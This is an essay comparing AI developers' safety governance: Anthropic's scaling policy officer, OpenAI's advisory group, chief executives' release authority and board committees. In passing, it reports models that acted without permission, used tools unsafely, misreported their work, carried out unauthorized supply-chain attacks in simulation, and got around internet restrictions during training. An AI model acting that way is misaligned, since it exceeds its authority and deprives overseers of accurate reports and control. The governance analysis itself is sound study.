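The list of six duties first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and its wording has stayed the same since. Version 2.2 listed seven duties.

| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
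|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the post | To reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy is well designed and implemented | To implement the policy |
| Changes to the policy | The officer proposes updates to the board | The officer proposes updates, with no addressee given |
| Approvals | Training and deployment, based on assessments of capabilities and safeguards | Development and deployment, based on risk assessments |
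| Powers over testing and training | The officer alone could order a full assessment of a model that did not otherwise need one, and limit further training of a model just below a threshold | No equivalent |
| Temporary safeguards | The officer and the chief executive could approve substitutes that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 | No equivalent |
| Informing the board and the trust | Before going ahead | Promptly after approving a Risk Report |
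| Serious breaches | The officer promptly notifies the board | The company promptly notifies the board if it has substantiated the report |
| Ambiguous wording | The company follows the officer's or the chief executive's judgment, and aims to clarify the text in the next update | The officer makes judgment calls |
| Redactions | No equivalent | The officer alone can find that the public report omits too much, which triggers external review if the report covers highly capable models |

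Some of these differences follow from the February 2026 rewrite. Version 2.2 required a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The officer's power to order an assessment earlier made sense only alongside that schedule. His power to limit training was also tied to this schedule. If a model came out just below a threshold, he could allow less than the usual fourfold growth until stronger safeguards were ready.

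Anthropic could argue that the general duty to approve development decisions covers both. Still, an officer who wants to slow a training run is in a better position with a specific power to do so than if he has to persuade the chief executive that his general approval duty extends that far.

The officer is also no longer explicitly assigned to propose changes to the board or to report serious breaches to it. The board probably receives more information than before, since the company must now update it quarterly on all reports of noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. But version 2.2 made one named person responsible for telling the board about serious breaches, while the current policy assigns that duty to "we", meaning the company.

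The change in timing matters more, because a board that learns of a decision before the company acts on it can object while the model is still unreleased, even if it has no formal power of approval.

The biggest change was in what the officer's approval means. Under version 2.2, the officer had to find either that a model was safely below a threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard, so he could refuse by pointing to an unmet requirement. Under version 3.4, outside certain narrow cases, he has to decide whether a written argument about risks and benefits is adequate. Refusing then means telling the chief executive that his judgment is wrong, which is harder than telling him that a test is missing.

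One change seems to have improved the officer's position. He can now decide on his own that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for an outsider to assess it. Under the policy, the chief executive cannot overrule him, because a finding by any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust is enough. But the finding leads to external review only if the report also covers a highly capable model, and whether it does is again a question of interpretation.

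### The shortfalls of 2024

The October 2024 review of the policy's first year covers McCandlish's time as the officer, though Anthropic describes it as the company's work and doesn't mention him. The review found four cases where the company had not met the full letter of its requirements.

Staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. They had used the time to get better results out of the model, which Anthropic thought improved the tests. In response, Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

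Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which can change the results a great deal. One was "best-of-N", in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best attempt. A model that solves a dangerous task in one of every ten tries, on average, will fail a single-attempt test 90% of the time. Someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a right answer will get at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The other technique was asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic's internal report had disclosed these gaps, and the company judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models. It began tracking such gaps systematically.

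In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to keep a model safely below a threshold as the company scaled it up. Anthropic explained that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure. The remaining case concerned the replacement of the autonomy tests, and the new policy removed the ambiguity there.

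In practice, the officer's compliance work requires someone to count days, read the methods of each test and compare them with a policy written before anyone had tried to follow it. None of the four lapses looks dangerous, and Anthropic deserves credit for finding and publishing them. An outsider probably could not have discovered the missing techniques.

In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. Each change had a decent reason, and it makes sense to change a deadline that leads to worse tests. But the company was assessing its own breaches while rewriting the requirements it had breached. It drew two lessons, first that its policies needed more flexibility and second that it needed to track compliance better. Someone whose only job was compliance might have reversed that order, or asked for a year of better tracking before loosening any rules.

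A similar account is also less certain to appear today. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish information periodically about internal reports of noncompliance. Under version 3.4, it "may" give public notice of a serious substantiated breach, though Risk Reports must still describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards set out in the previous report.

### One person with several jobs

There is a good case for having a single officer. If a committee approves a bad risk assessment, each member can believe that someone else checked the weak part. With one named officer, the board and staff know whom to ask. Someone who applies the rules every week learns which of them don't work, so it makes sense to let him propose changes. Someone who understands what the drafters were trying to prevent also has to interpret the policy, often at short notice, when a new model or jailbreak doesn't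 fit the wording. A co-founder who is also a leading scientist may find it easier than a compliance manager to stand up to a chief executive, although his rank and stake in the company also count against his independence.

The officer's combined roles are a problem because one person's reading of the policy can decide what it requires, whether a Risk Report is approved and most of the outcome of a complaint. Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic believes the policy required a test that nobody ran. She asks the officer, who interprets the policy as making the test optional. He and the chief executive approve the Risk Report. She files a complaint, which may go to the officer, and he can answer that there was no breach because his interpretation settles what the policy requires. A few months later, he and the chief executive propose an amendment that makes the test explicitly optional. All of this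 could happen even if everyone acted in good faith and followed every procedure.

Anthropic has some protection against this. The evaluator could complain to another executive, or to a board member if her complaint concerned the officer's own conduct. The board would have to approve the amendment. At least two hundred employees can read the full report, and an outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The trust can also ask for an external review of a report.

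Most of these checks operate after the decision, and the annual check covers only procedure. If the officer has decided that a test was optional, an auditor looking for skipped steps may well accept that none was skipped. The policy provides no way to appeal the officer's interpretation itself.

One person can reasonably keep the duties of proposing, implementing and approving, especially while the chief executive and the board also take part. Interpretation is the first duty Anthropic should give to someone else, or it should at least require the officer to disclose his interpretations. He could write down each significant one with his reasons, send it to the board when he makes it, and publish it with the next Risk Report. This would take a few hours a month and give the evaluator something specific to challenge. A footnote in version 2.2 made a weaker promise to clarify ambiguities in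 the next update, and Anthropic could start by restoring it.

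## Advisory groups and review councils

On the most natural reading of its policy, Anthropic cannot finish a Risk Report until its Responsible Scaling Officer approves it, so he can delay one by not acting. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations, so it cannot delay a decision this way. It has to reach a view before the decision and persuade the person who makes it.

In Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster", a reference to blocking a vote in the US Senate by prolonging debate. The clause also lets leadership make decisions "without the SAG's participation", even if the group isn't late and the matter isn't urgent. A narrower clause could have given the group ten working days to report before leadership could go ahead. As written, the clause would let the chief executive of the company that built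 Heron, the invented model, approve the release before the group met, so he wouldn't have to reject its request for two more months of work on the filter.

The group still has more influence than "advisory" implies, because it settles several questions itself before any recommendation reaches the chief executive.

### Appointment and terms

The framework describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants to keep some knowledge and experience in the group while bringing in fresh perspectives.

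The framework sets no minimum size or quorum for the group and doesn't list the specialisms it must include. It also has no rule on removing a member before the year is up, but leadership would rarely need one because it can let a troublesome member's term run out and appoint somebody else without giving a reason. A single three-year term with no renewal would remove that option, but OpenAI would find it harder to replace members whose expertise had gone out of date.

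The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The framework doesn't mention voting. If the chair of a five-person group thought a safeguard was adequate and the other four members disagreed, the group's recommendation would apparently follow the chair's view.

In an emergency, OpenAI can ask the group to fast-track a report, and the chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no deadline for fast-track or ordinary reviews.

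### What the group decides and what it recommends

| Question | The group's part | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model, if the answer is unclear? | Decides | The group |
| Is the threat model (the account of how a capability could lead to severe harm) sound? | Reviews and approves | The group |
| Does the company need more evidence? | Asks for deeper study or an outside opinion | The group, though leadership need not wait for the results |
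| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Makes the determination | Unclear |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Assesses them and makes a recommendation | Leadership |
| Should the company accept the residual risk and release the model? | Makes a recommendation, with reasons | Leadership |
| Should the Preparedness Framework change? | Reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation | Leadership |

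The group's power to decide which models are covered is the only one that the framework expressly calls final, and it applies only "in cases of ambiguity", so someone has to notice the ambiguity first. A product team that sincerely regards its new model as a minor update would not refer it to the group. In April 2025, the day before the current framework came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", but doesn't identify who made that judgment. The same classification today could keep a model out of the process without the group hearing of it. To limit this risk, OpenAI also covers incremental updates whose abilities increase unexpectedly, but staff have to do some testing to detect the increase.

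The group's most important power may be approving threat models, which it does long before anyone proposes a release. A threat model identifies the specific harms a capability could cause and sets the corresponding thresholds. If the group accepts that the main biological danger comes from novices copying known weapons, staff will build their tests around novices. But the main thresholds also appear in the published framework, and the group can only recommend changes to that text. It is unclear what would happen if the group approved a threat model that implied a lower threshold than the published one.

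The group also monitors what OpenAI calls Research Categories. These are abilities, such as long-range autonomy or deliberate underperformance on tests, that could contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI doesn't yet track with formal thresholds. It receives the results of periodic reviews and judges whether the evidence is strong enough to justify recommending changes to the framework or to internal practice.

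It is less clear whether leadership can overrule a determination about a threshold. The framework has the group determine that a model has crossed a threshold "and therefore recommend" safeguards, so the crossing is a finding and the safeguards are advice. Appendix B gives leadership "all final decisions". On a strict reading, the chief executive could reject the group's advice but would have to accept its finding about what the model can do. That would be a sensible division of labour, and if OpenAI intends it, the company could state it in one sentence of the new framework.

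In its finding on safeguards, the group considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the strength of the protections, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. To judge the baseline, it reviews any model from another developer that has crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence of how that developer protects it. Marginal risk is therefore a routine part of the group's reasoning. OpenAI must announce when it lowers its safeguards on this ground, but not when the baseline only helps persuade the group that the existing safeguards are enough. In practice, the two cases could be very hard to tell apart.

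The instruction to keep recommendations targeted and non-disruptive applies when the group is not satisfied. In the Heron case, before asking for two more months, the group should consider whether the company could release the model to vetted laboratories while engineers repair the filter. This is reasonable up to a point, because colleagues soon learn to ignore a reviewer who answers every doubt by telling them to stop, and a well-chosen condition can remove most of a risk with little disruption.

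But the framework requires the group to look for the least disruptive remedy without requiring leadership to choose the more cautious course when the evidence is evenly balanced, or to explain its decision when it departs from the group's advice. Because members can only make recommendations, they already have a reason to ask for what they are likely to get. The instruction may lead them to drop a request that leadership would have granted.

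### What the group must put in writing

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group, the group's decision, and its reasoning. The recommendation to leadership must include a rationale.

The framework doesn't require anyone to record how members split, or why leadership rejected a recommendation. When OpenAI publishes its reasons for a major release, it doesn't have to disclose what the group advised, so outsiders can't tell whether leadership followed the advice.

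An employee has a better chance of noticing that leadership departed from the group's recommendation, because they could ask for a summary of it and compare that with what the company released. OpenAI can limit what it provides when the information is highly sensitive, which may well be the case for the most dangerous models. Employees also have to know that a review took place before they can ask about it. One former employee, describing the period before the current framework, told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise.

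OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the group a smaller role. Recommendations from the group and from external experts inform the written justification for accepting a model's risks "as available and appropriate". If that qualifier applies to both, OpenAI could write a justification without the group's advice, just as leadership can decide without it under Appendix B. The document also covers harmful manipulation, a risk category that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, but doesn't explain what expertise the group would bring to it.

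The group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but for the Frontier Governance Framework it is one of seven officers or bodies that may propose an update, including the general counsel and the head of Preparedness. The legal department runs that process and determines which updates are necessary, so OpenAI could change its commitments under California law without consulting the group. Lawyers have good reason to control a document that exists to satisfy a statute, but some of its contents, such as the descriptions of dangerous capabilities, require specialist knowledge.

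### The framework since August 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its April 2025 framework but does not appear to have replaced it yet. It still applied the old framework when it rated Astra Critical, and on 28 September it said it was "working on a framework to codify" its new training practices. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part in the rewrite. Under the existing rules, the advisory group should review the new text and make a recommendation, and leadership would then decide.

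In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that the group will survive the rewrite. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to send the group a Capabilities Report on every covered model before release, so the word "may" could mean that review has become optional. The looser wording could also simply reflect a longer list of decisions, since the post covers decisions made during research, many of which never went to the group under the old framework.

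The people the group works with have changed too. Its members oversee the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", a post that the framework doesn't define. In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff that he was leaving. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new job covers both research and safety, so she is presumably now the group's partner. In the memo announcing the change, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. Because the group can't delay a release, it needs evidence early, and faster releases weaken it even if its formal powers stay the same.

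The same month, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though the company disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would set up a Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced cyber defenders from outside the company into close collaboration with its teams (Coulton, 2025). The council is separate from the SAG, and the Frontier Governance Framework, published five months later, doesn't mention it. The SAG can ask independent experts for opinions on the evidence it reviews, but it doesn't have to.

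### Who sits on the group

In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked there for five years, had chaired the group for about two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which protections were necessary. The framework OpenAI published that day did not name the other members.

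Agarwal's tenure began around February 2025. If the one-year term also applies to the chair, her term would have ended in early 2026 unless leadership reappointed her. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a later chair or any other member. It also hasn't published the group's size or its members' fields.

OpenAI nevertheless cites the group's judgment in public disputes. When the Midas Project challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company based this claim on "proxy evaluations", or indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed it. Indirect tests leave more to expert judgment, and readers have to accept that judgment here without knowing who the experts were, what they read, or whether any of them disagreed.

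### Councils and reviewers at other companies

Google DeepMind gave its councils more power than OpenAI gave its group. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies had to review and approve the company's response plan when a Google model reached an alert threshold. Examples of these bodies were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company also could not release the model generally until the appropriate body found its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, to be adequate.

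A council with that power can stop a release by withholding its agreement. The framework didn't specify which council would handle which model, which was a weakness because the three might not have been equally demanding. Google DeepMind did name the leaders of two of them. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company revised its framework in September 2025, so these arrangements may have changed.

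Other developers' 2025 frameworks mostly gave the decision to executives. At Microsoft, staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, who made the final decision. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement, but without a standing advisory group between staff and executives.

Amazon was more specific about who had to be told when a model exceeded a threshold. Evaluators had to report the finding to the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then had to approve the protections before deployment.

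Meta said that "a leadership team" could ask for more testing, require further protections or approve the model, but it did not name the team's members or their positions. xAI wrote in August 2025 that it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner is responsible for reducing a risk, which is a different job from deciding whether to release a model despite it.

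Naming an office is a useful compromise between naming a person and naming nobody. An Amazon engineer could look up the chief security officer in the company directory, but a Meta engineer who wanted to warn the leadership team would first have had to find out who was on it.

### A group compared with one officer

No single person is well placed to judge a laboratory trial with novices, an attack on a hardened browser and a test for deceptive behaviour. A group can include people who know each field, and it can also catch more mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing that test questions leaked into Heron's training data. If their chances are independent, at least one of them would notice the leak about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

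Real reviewers are much less independent than that. They read the same Capabilities Report, and if its drafters left out the evaluator's suspicion, all five could miss it. The SAG therefore has good reason to use its power to seek outside opinions, particularly on evidence that comes from a single team. A reviewer who spots the problem also has to be able to influence the decision. Under OpenAI's rules, the chair could hear the objection, reject it and send up a recommendation that doesn't mention it.

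Shared responsibility can make members braver, since an executive who wants a different answer has to win over several people, and a doubter may find an ally. It can also make each member less careful. At OpenAI, leadership can cite the group's advice to defend a decision, while the group can say that it only advised. The chair's final say reduces this problem inside the company because one person answers for the recommendation, but it also makes the group more like a single officer with expert assistants, so the group gains less from having many members.

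There are decent arguments for keeping members' names private. Foreign intelligence services would like to know who assesses OpenAI's most dangerous models, and reviewers may speak more freely if they don't expect strangers to blame them online. But neither argument prevents the company from publishing the group's size, its range of expertise, or how often leadership departs from its advice. Both arguments are also weaker for the chair, whom OpenAI was willing to name in 2025. The post rotates, so the person who judged a safeguard sufficient may have left it by the time the safeguard fails, and without a public list of past chairs, outsiders wouldn't know whom to ask.

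## The chief executive as final decider

OpenAI's advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the Preparedness Framework defines as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model.

Of the seven developers compared below, only OpenAI and Anthropic name the chief executive as an approver. The table describes 2025 frameworks for the other five, and at least one of them, Google DeepMind, has since revised its rules.

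| Developer | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can reverse | What is unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticize it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named in the policy's governance rules | What happens if the two executives disagree |
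| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | Who the delegate is, and whether leadership must explain a departure from the advice |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Nobody named | Which council handles which model, and whether an executive can overrule it |
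| Meta | Nobody named | "A leadership team" | Nobody named | The team's members and their positions |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | Whether the chief executive takes part |
| Amazon | Evaluators report to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leaders | Nobody named | Which leaders, and what happens if they disagree |
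| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named, though the company planned to appoint "risk owners" | Nobody named | Who decides on a release |

Directors usually leave the running of a company to the chief executive, so decisions that the rules assign to nobody probably tend to go to him or someone he manages. Google DeepMind was the clearest exception, because its models needed a council's agreement before general release.

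Anthropic's prospectus also leaves open who can stop a launch, though it discloses that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

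### How much discretion OpenAI's chief executive has

Altman may reject the advisory group's advice, and Appendix B also lets him decide without it. If he rejects a recommendation, the company has a document giving the group's reasons. The board's committee can demand that document, and an employee can ask for a summary of it. The document may not exist if he goes ahead before the group has reported.

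The framework still limits what he can properly decide. A model at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, with no exception for leadership. A chief executive who releases a model against the group's advice must therefore judge the safeguards sufficient himself. The product's value does not justify releasing a model whose safeguards he considers inadequate. Anthropic's two approvers have more discretion, since their Risk Report may argue that the benefits justify a risk that its safeguards have not removed.

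But OpenAI's leadership can also change the limit, because it decides on amendments to the framework. At Anthropic that decision belongs to the board.

Leadership also sets the staffing and budget for safeguards. In the Heron example, the advisory group wanted two more months of work on the filter, an estimate that depends on how many engineers are assigned to it. A chief executive who finds the delay too long could assign more engineers, or leave the team as it is and treat the delay as a reason to overrule the group.

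The framework sets no conditions on whom Altman can choose as his delegate. He could give the final decision on a release to the head of safety, or to the executive whose product depends on the model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published whom he has designated, if anyone, or for which decisions.

He can also be more cautious than his advisers. If the group recommended release and he still had doubts, he could hold the model back, and the framework would not require him to give a reason.

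### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to work through difficult tasks with little human involvement. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it was withholding it.

In internal tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays these findings from a Wall Street Journal report. They matter under OpenAI's framework because one argument staff can use to show that a misaligned model is safe is that it reliably follows instructions, and the framework lists lying to a user as evidence against that.

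CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. The quoted remarks include no test scores or passing marks.

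Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate was responsible for the decision. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said which of them made it, or what the advisory group recommended. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of "holding back" a release when "we need more time". This suggests a delay rather than a cancellation, but it's unclear who "we" refers to.

At least four accounts fit these facts, and all would have led to much the same announcement. The group may have advised against release and Altman agreed, or he may have been more cautious than the group. Jain may have been the delegate. Or Altman may have wanted to launch but changed his mind because he expected the board's committee to stop him, in which case the committee's power mattered a great deal even though no one used it.

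The episode is also limited evidence of what happens when safety and sales conflict, because a chief executive who cared only about revenue might have made the same choice. A model that ignores its user's limits and then misdescribes what it did is a bad product, and many business customers would have complained. OpenAI was also facing scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in and had just stopped training, testing and tool use with its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions.

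OpenAI had decided differently about GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity and released that same month. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on), as Mint also reported. The institute stressed that these were simulations and no real systems were attacked. OpenAI may have been right both times, since the models differed and it released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities. But someone judged how much overstepping was too much, and outsiders cannot check that judgment without knowing the passing mark.

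### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations instead of releasing it to everyone, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. This probably cost the company more than a short delay would have, since it kept its strongest model from most of its customers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to have required this restriction, because none of the four thresholds in the current version covers cyberattacks. The policy says Anthropic may take cautious steps it hasn't promised, including refusing to deploy a model. The restriction therefore seems to have been voluntary, which is to the company's credit, but it also means the company could have lifted it without breaking a threshold rule.

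The policy also leaves some doubt about who had to approve the restriction. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on plans that follow from a Risk Report, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly who decided on the restriction. Its current reporting rules distinguish between models deployed publicly and those deployed internally, and a model available only to chosen outside organizations doesn't clearly belong in either category.

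In these two cases, each company applied a standard and gave up some revenue as a result. The cases don't show that anyone inside either company could have forced the chief executive to apply the standard. Showing that would require a case in which a chief executive wanted to release a model and another person or body stopped him.

### The case for executive authority

OpenAI's rule that the advisory group cannot "filibuster" reflects a concern for speed. A chief executive can decide overnight, without waiting for a committee to meet. Speed matters most when someone has to stop a model, and OpenAI has already given that power to people well below Altman. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alarms go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity themselves.

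Even stopping a model can be slow. On 20 September, according to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let many people stop a model, but a much weaker reason to let one person release it, because few releases are so urgent that a second approver couldn't be found in time. A rule could make an exception for releases that fix a safety problem, such as an update with a stronger filter.

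A chief executive also has more information than anyone else in the company, and can weigh the test results against the security budget, customer contracts and knowledge of competitors' plans. Anthropic's procedure relies on this knowledge, because the board and the trust usually see a Risk Report only after the two executives have decided.

But most of this information comes from people the chief executive manages, and he controls much of what the board hears. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. That loss of trust still weakens the argument from information, because directors can't judge a chief executive's decisions if they can't rely on what he tells them.

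Having one final decider should also make it clear whom to blame. OpenAI's rules identify that person, or at least the person who can choose them. In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, though, the public heard from Jain, who may or may not have had final authority. OpenAI could easily fix this by stating in each system card who accepted the residual risk and on what date. Foreign spies would learn little from this, since the chief executive is already famous and a delegate would probably be another senior executive.

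CBS News reports that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI czar, argues that the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. He may not mean that chief executives should decide alone, but his position would often have that effect at companies whose frameworks name no other approver.

### The case against it

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes the strongest version of the revenue objection. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the number of incidents alone doesn't show why they happened.

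The objection holds even if chief executives aren't greedy. Suppose Heron would earn its developer $40 million a month, so delaying its release by two months to work on the filter would cost $80 million. Suppose also that releasing it without the work carries a one in 2,000 chance of a disaster costing $200 billion, and that the work would remove this risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so society should prefer to wait. But if the company would pay for only a twentieth of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million, and it would do better financially by launching on Tuesday. A conscientious chief executive would count the other $95 million, but would have to explain the lost sales to investors.

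A defender could reply that directors face similar temptations. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the prospect of profit could easily dazzle the OpenAI Foundation's board, since it shares many members with the board of the business. This is a good reason to be careful about who else gets a veto, but it does little to justify leaving the decision with the chief executive, who has to meet the sales targets.

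Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model can lose its position as well as two months' sales. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to follow its safety recommendations unilaterally. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down and accept external evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea, according to CBS News. Both men already have considerable power to delay their companies' models, so their support for a common slowdown suggests they doubt either company could hold back alone for long.

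Moving the final decision to a committee would help only partly without rules for the whole industry, because the committee would face the same competitors. Under Anthropic's policy, the two executives need the agreement of the board and the trust when marginal risk plays a major role, which is when the argument depends heavily on competitors' behaviour. Anthropic evidently thought a second approver was worth having in those cases. It also writes that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's rules on marginal risk leave the decision with its leadership.

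The chief executive's control over his advisers' jobs is harder to defend. At OpenAI, he or his delegate could replace the whole advisory group within a year by not renewing its members' terms. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes, could have affected the people who prepare the group's evidence even if it did not change the group itself. Frazier raises a related concern about Anthropic, whose founders helped select the first trustees of the body meant to check them.

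There is a practical case for letting the chief executive appoint the advisers. If he wants to avoid a disaster, he has every reason to choose good ones, and he knows better than a part-time director which of his staff understand the models. But he could keep the power to nominate advisers while the board approved each appointment and any decision not to renew one. Without some such protection, he may never need to reject the group's advice, because the members who would have given him unwelcome advice may be gone or may have learned not to offer it.

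## Boards, committees and trusts

A check on a chief executive has to come from people he can't replace, which usually rules out his advisers. At most companies those people are the directors, who hire the chief executive and can fire him. OpenAI has added a safety committee inside the nonprofit that controls the business, and Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its directors.

A body above the chief executive may be able to see, question or reverse his decisions, or replace him. If a release has to wait for answers, the power to question amounts to a short veto. Dismissal is the hardest of these powers to use over a single release, so a board that can only fire people will probably accept many decisions it dislikes. If the directors of Heron's developer disliked Tuesday's launch, they could fire the chief executive the following week, but they would lose a leader over a leaky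 filter, and the model would stay on sale until somebody withdrew it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that trains and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. The Foundation owns 26% of the business, as Stokel-Walker notes, but a special class of stock lets the Foundation's board appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

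The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Both men can observe the business's board but don't vote on it. When OpenAI reorganized the committee in September 2024, it named three other members: the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

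The committee's present position came out of negotiations between OpenAI and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI had planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general pressed for changes, and in October 2025 they agreed, subject to conditions, not to oppose a revised plan.

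Paragraph 11 of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most important condition here. It lets the committee order stronger protections, or stop a model's release altogether, even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Because of that last phrase, the committee doesn't have to find that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. Even if Heron's testing team had reported the model as below the threshold, a committee with the power in paragraph 11 could have stopped the release because it doubted the finding or worried about a danger the framework doesn't mention.

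In February 2025, before the memorandum, OpenAI described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The memorandum made that power harder to take away, since neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent and disputes go to a San Francisco court. But it requires only advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority. California could argue that OpenAI can't weaken the committee's power because the memorandum says the committee "will continue to have" it. OpenAI could answer that the notice clause would be unnecessary if such changes were forbidden.

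Another paragraph may give the committee a stronger power. The Foundation and the business promised to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. If the contract does what that phrase suggests, the business could not release a model until the committee approved, so the committee could block a release by doing nothing.

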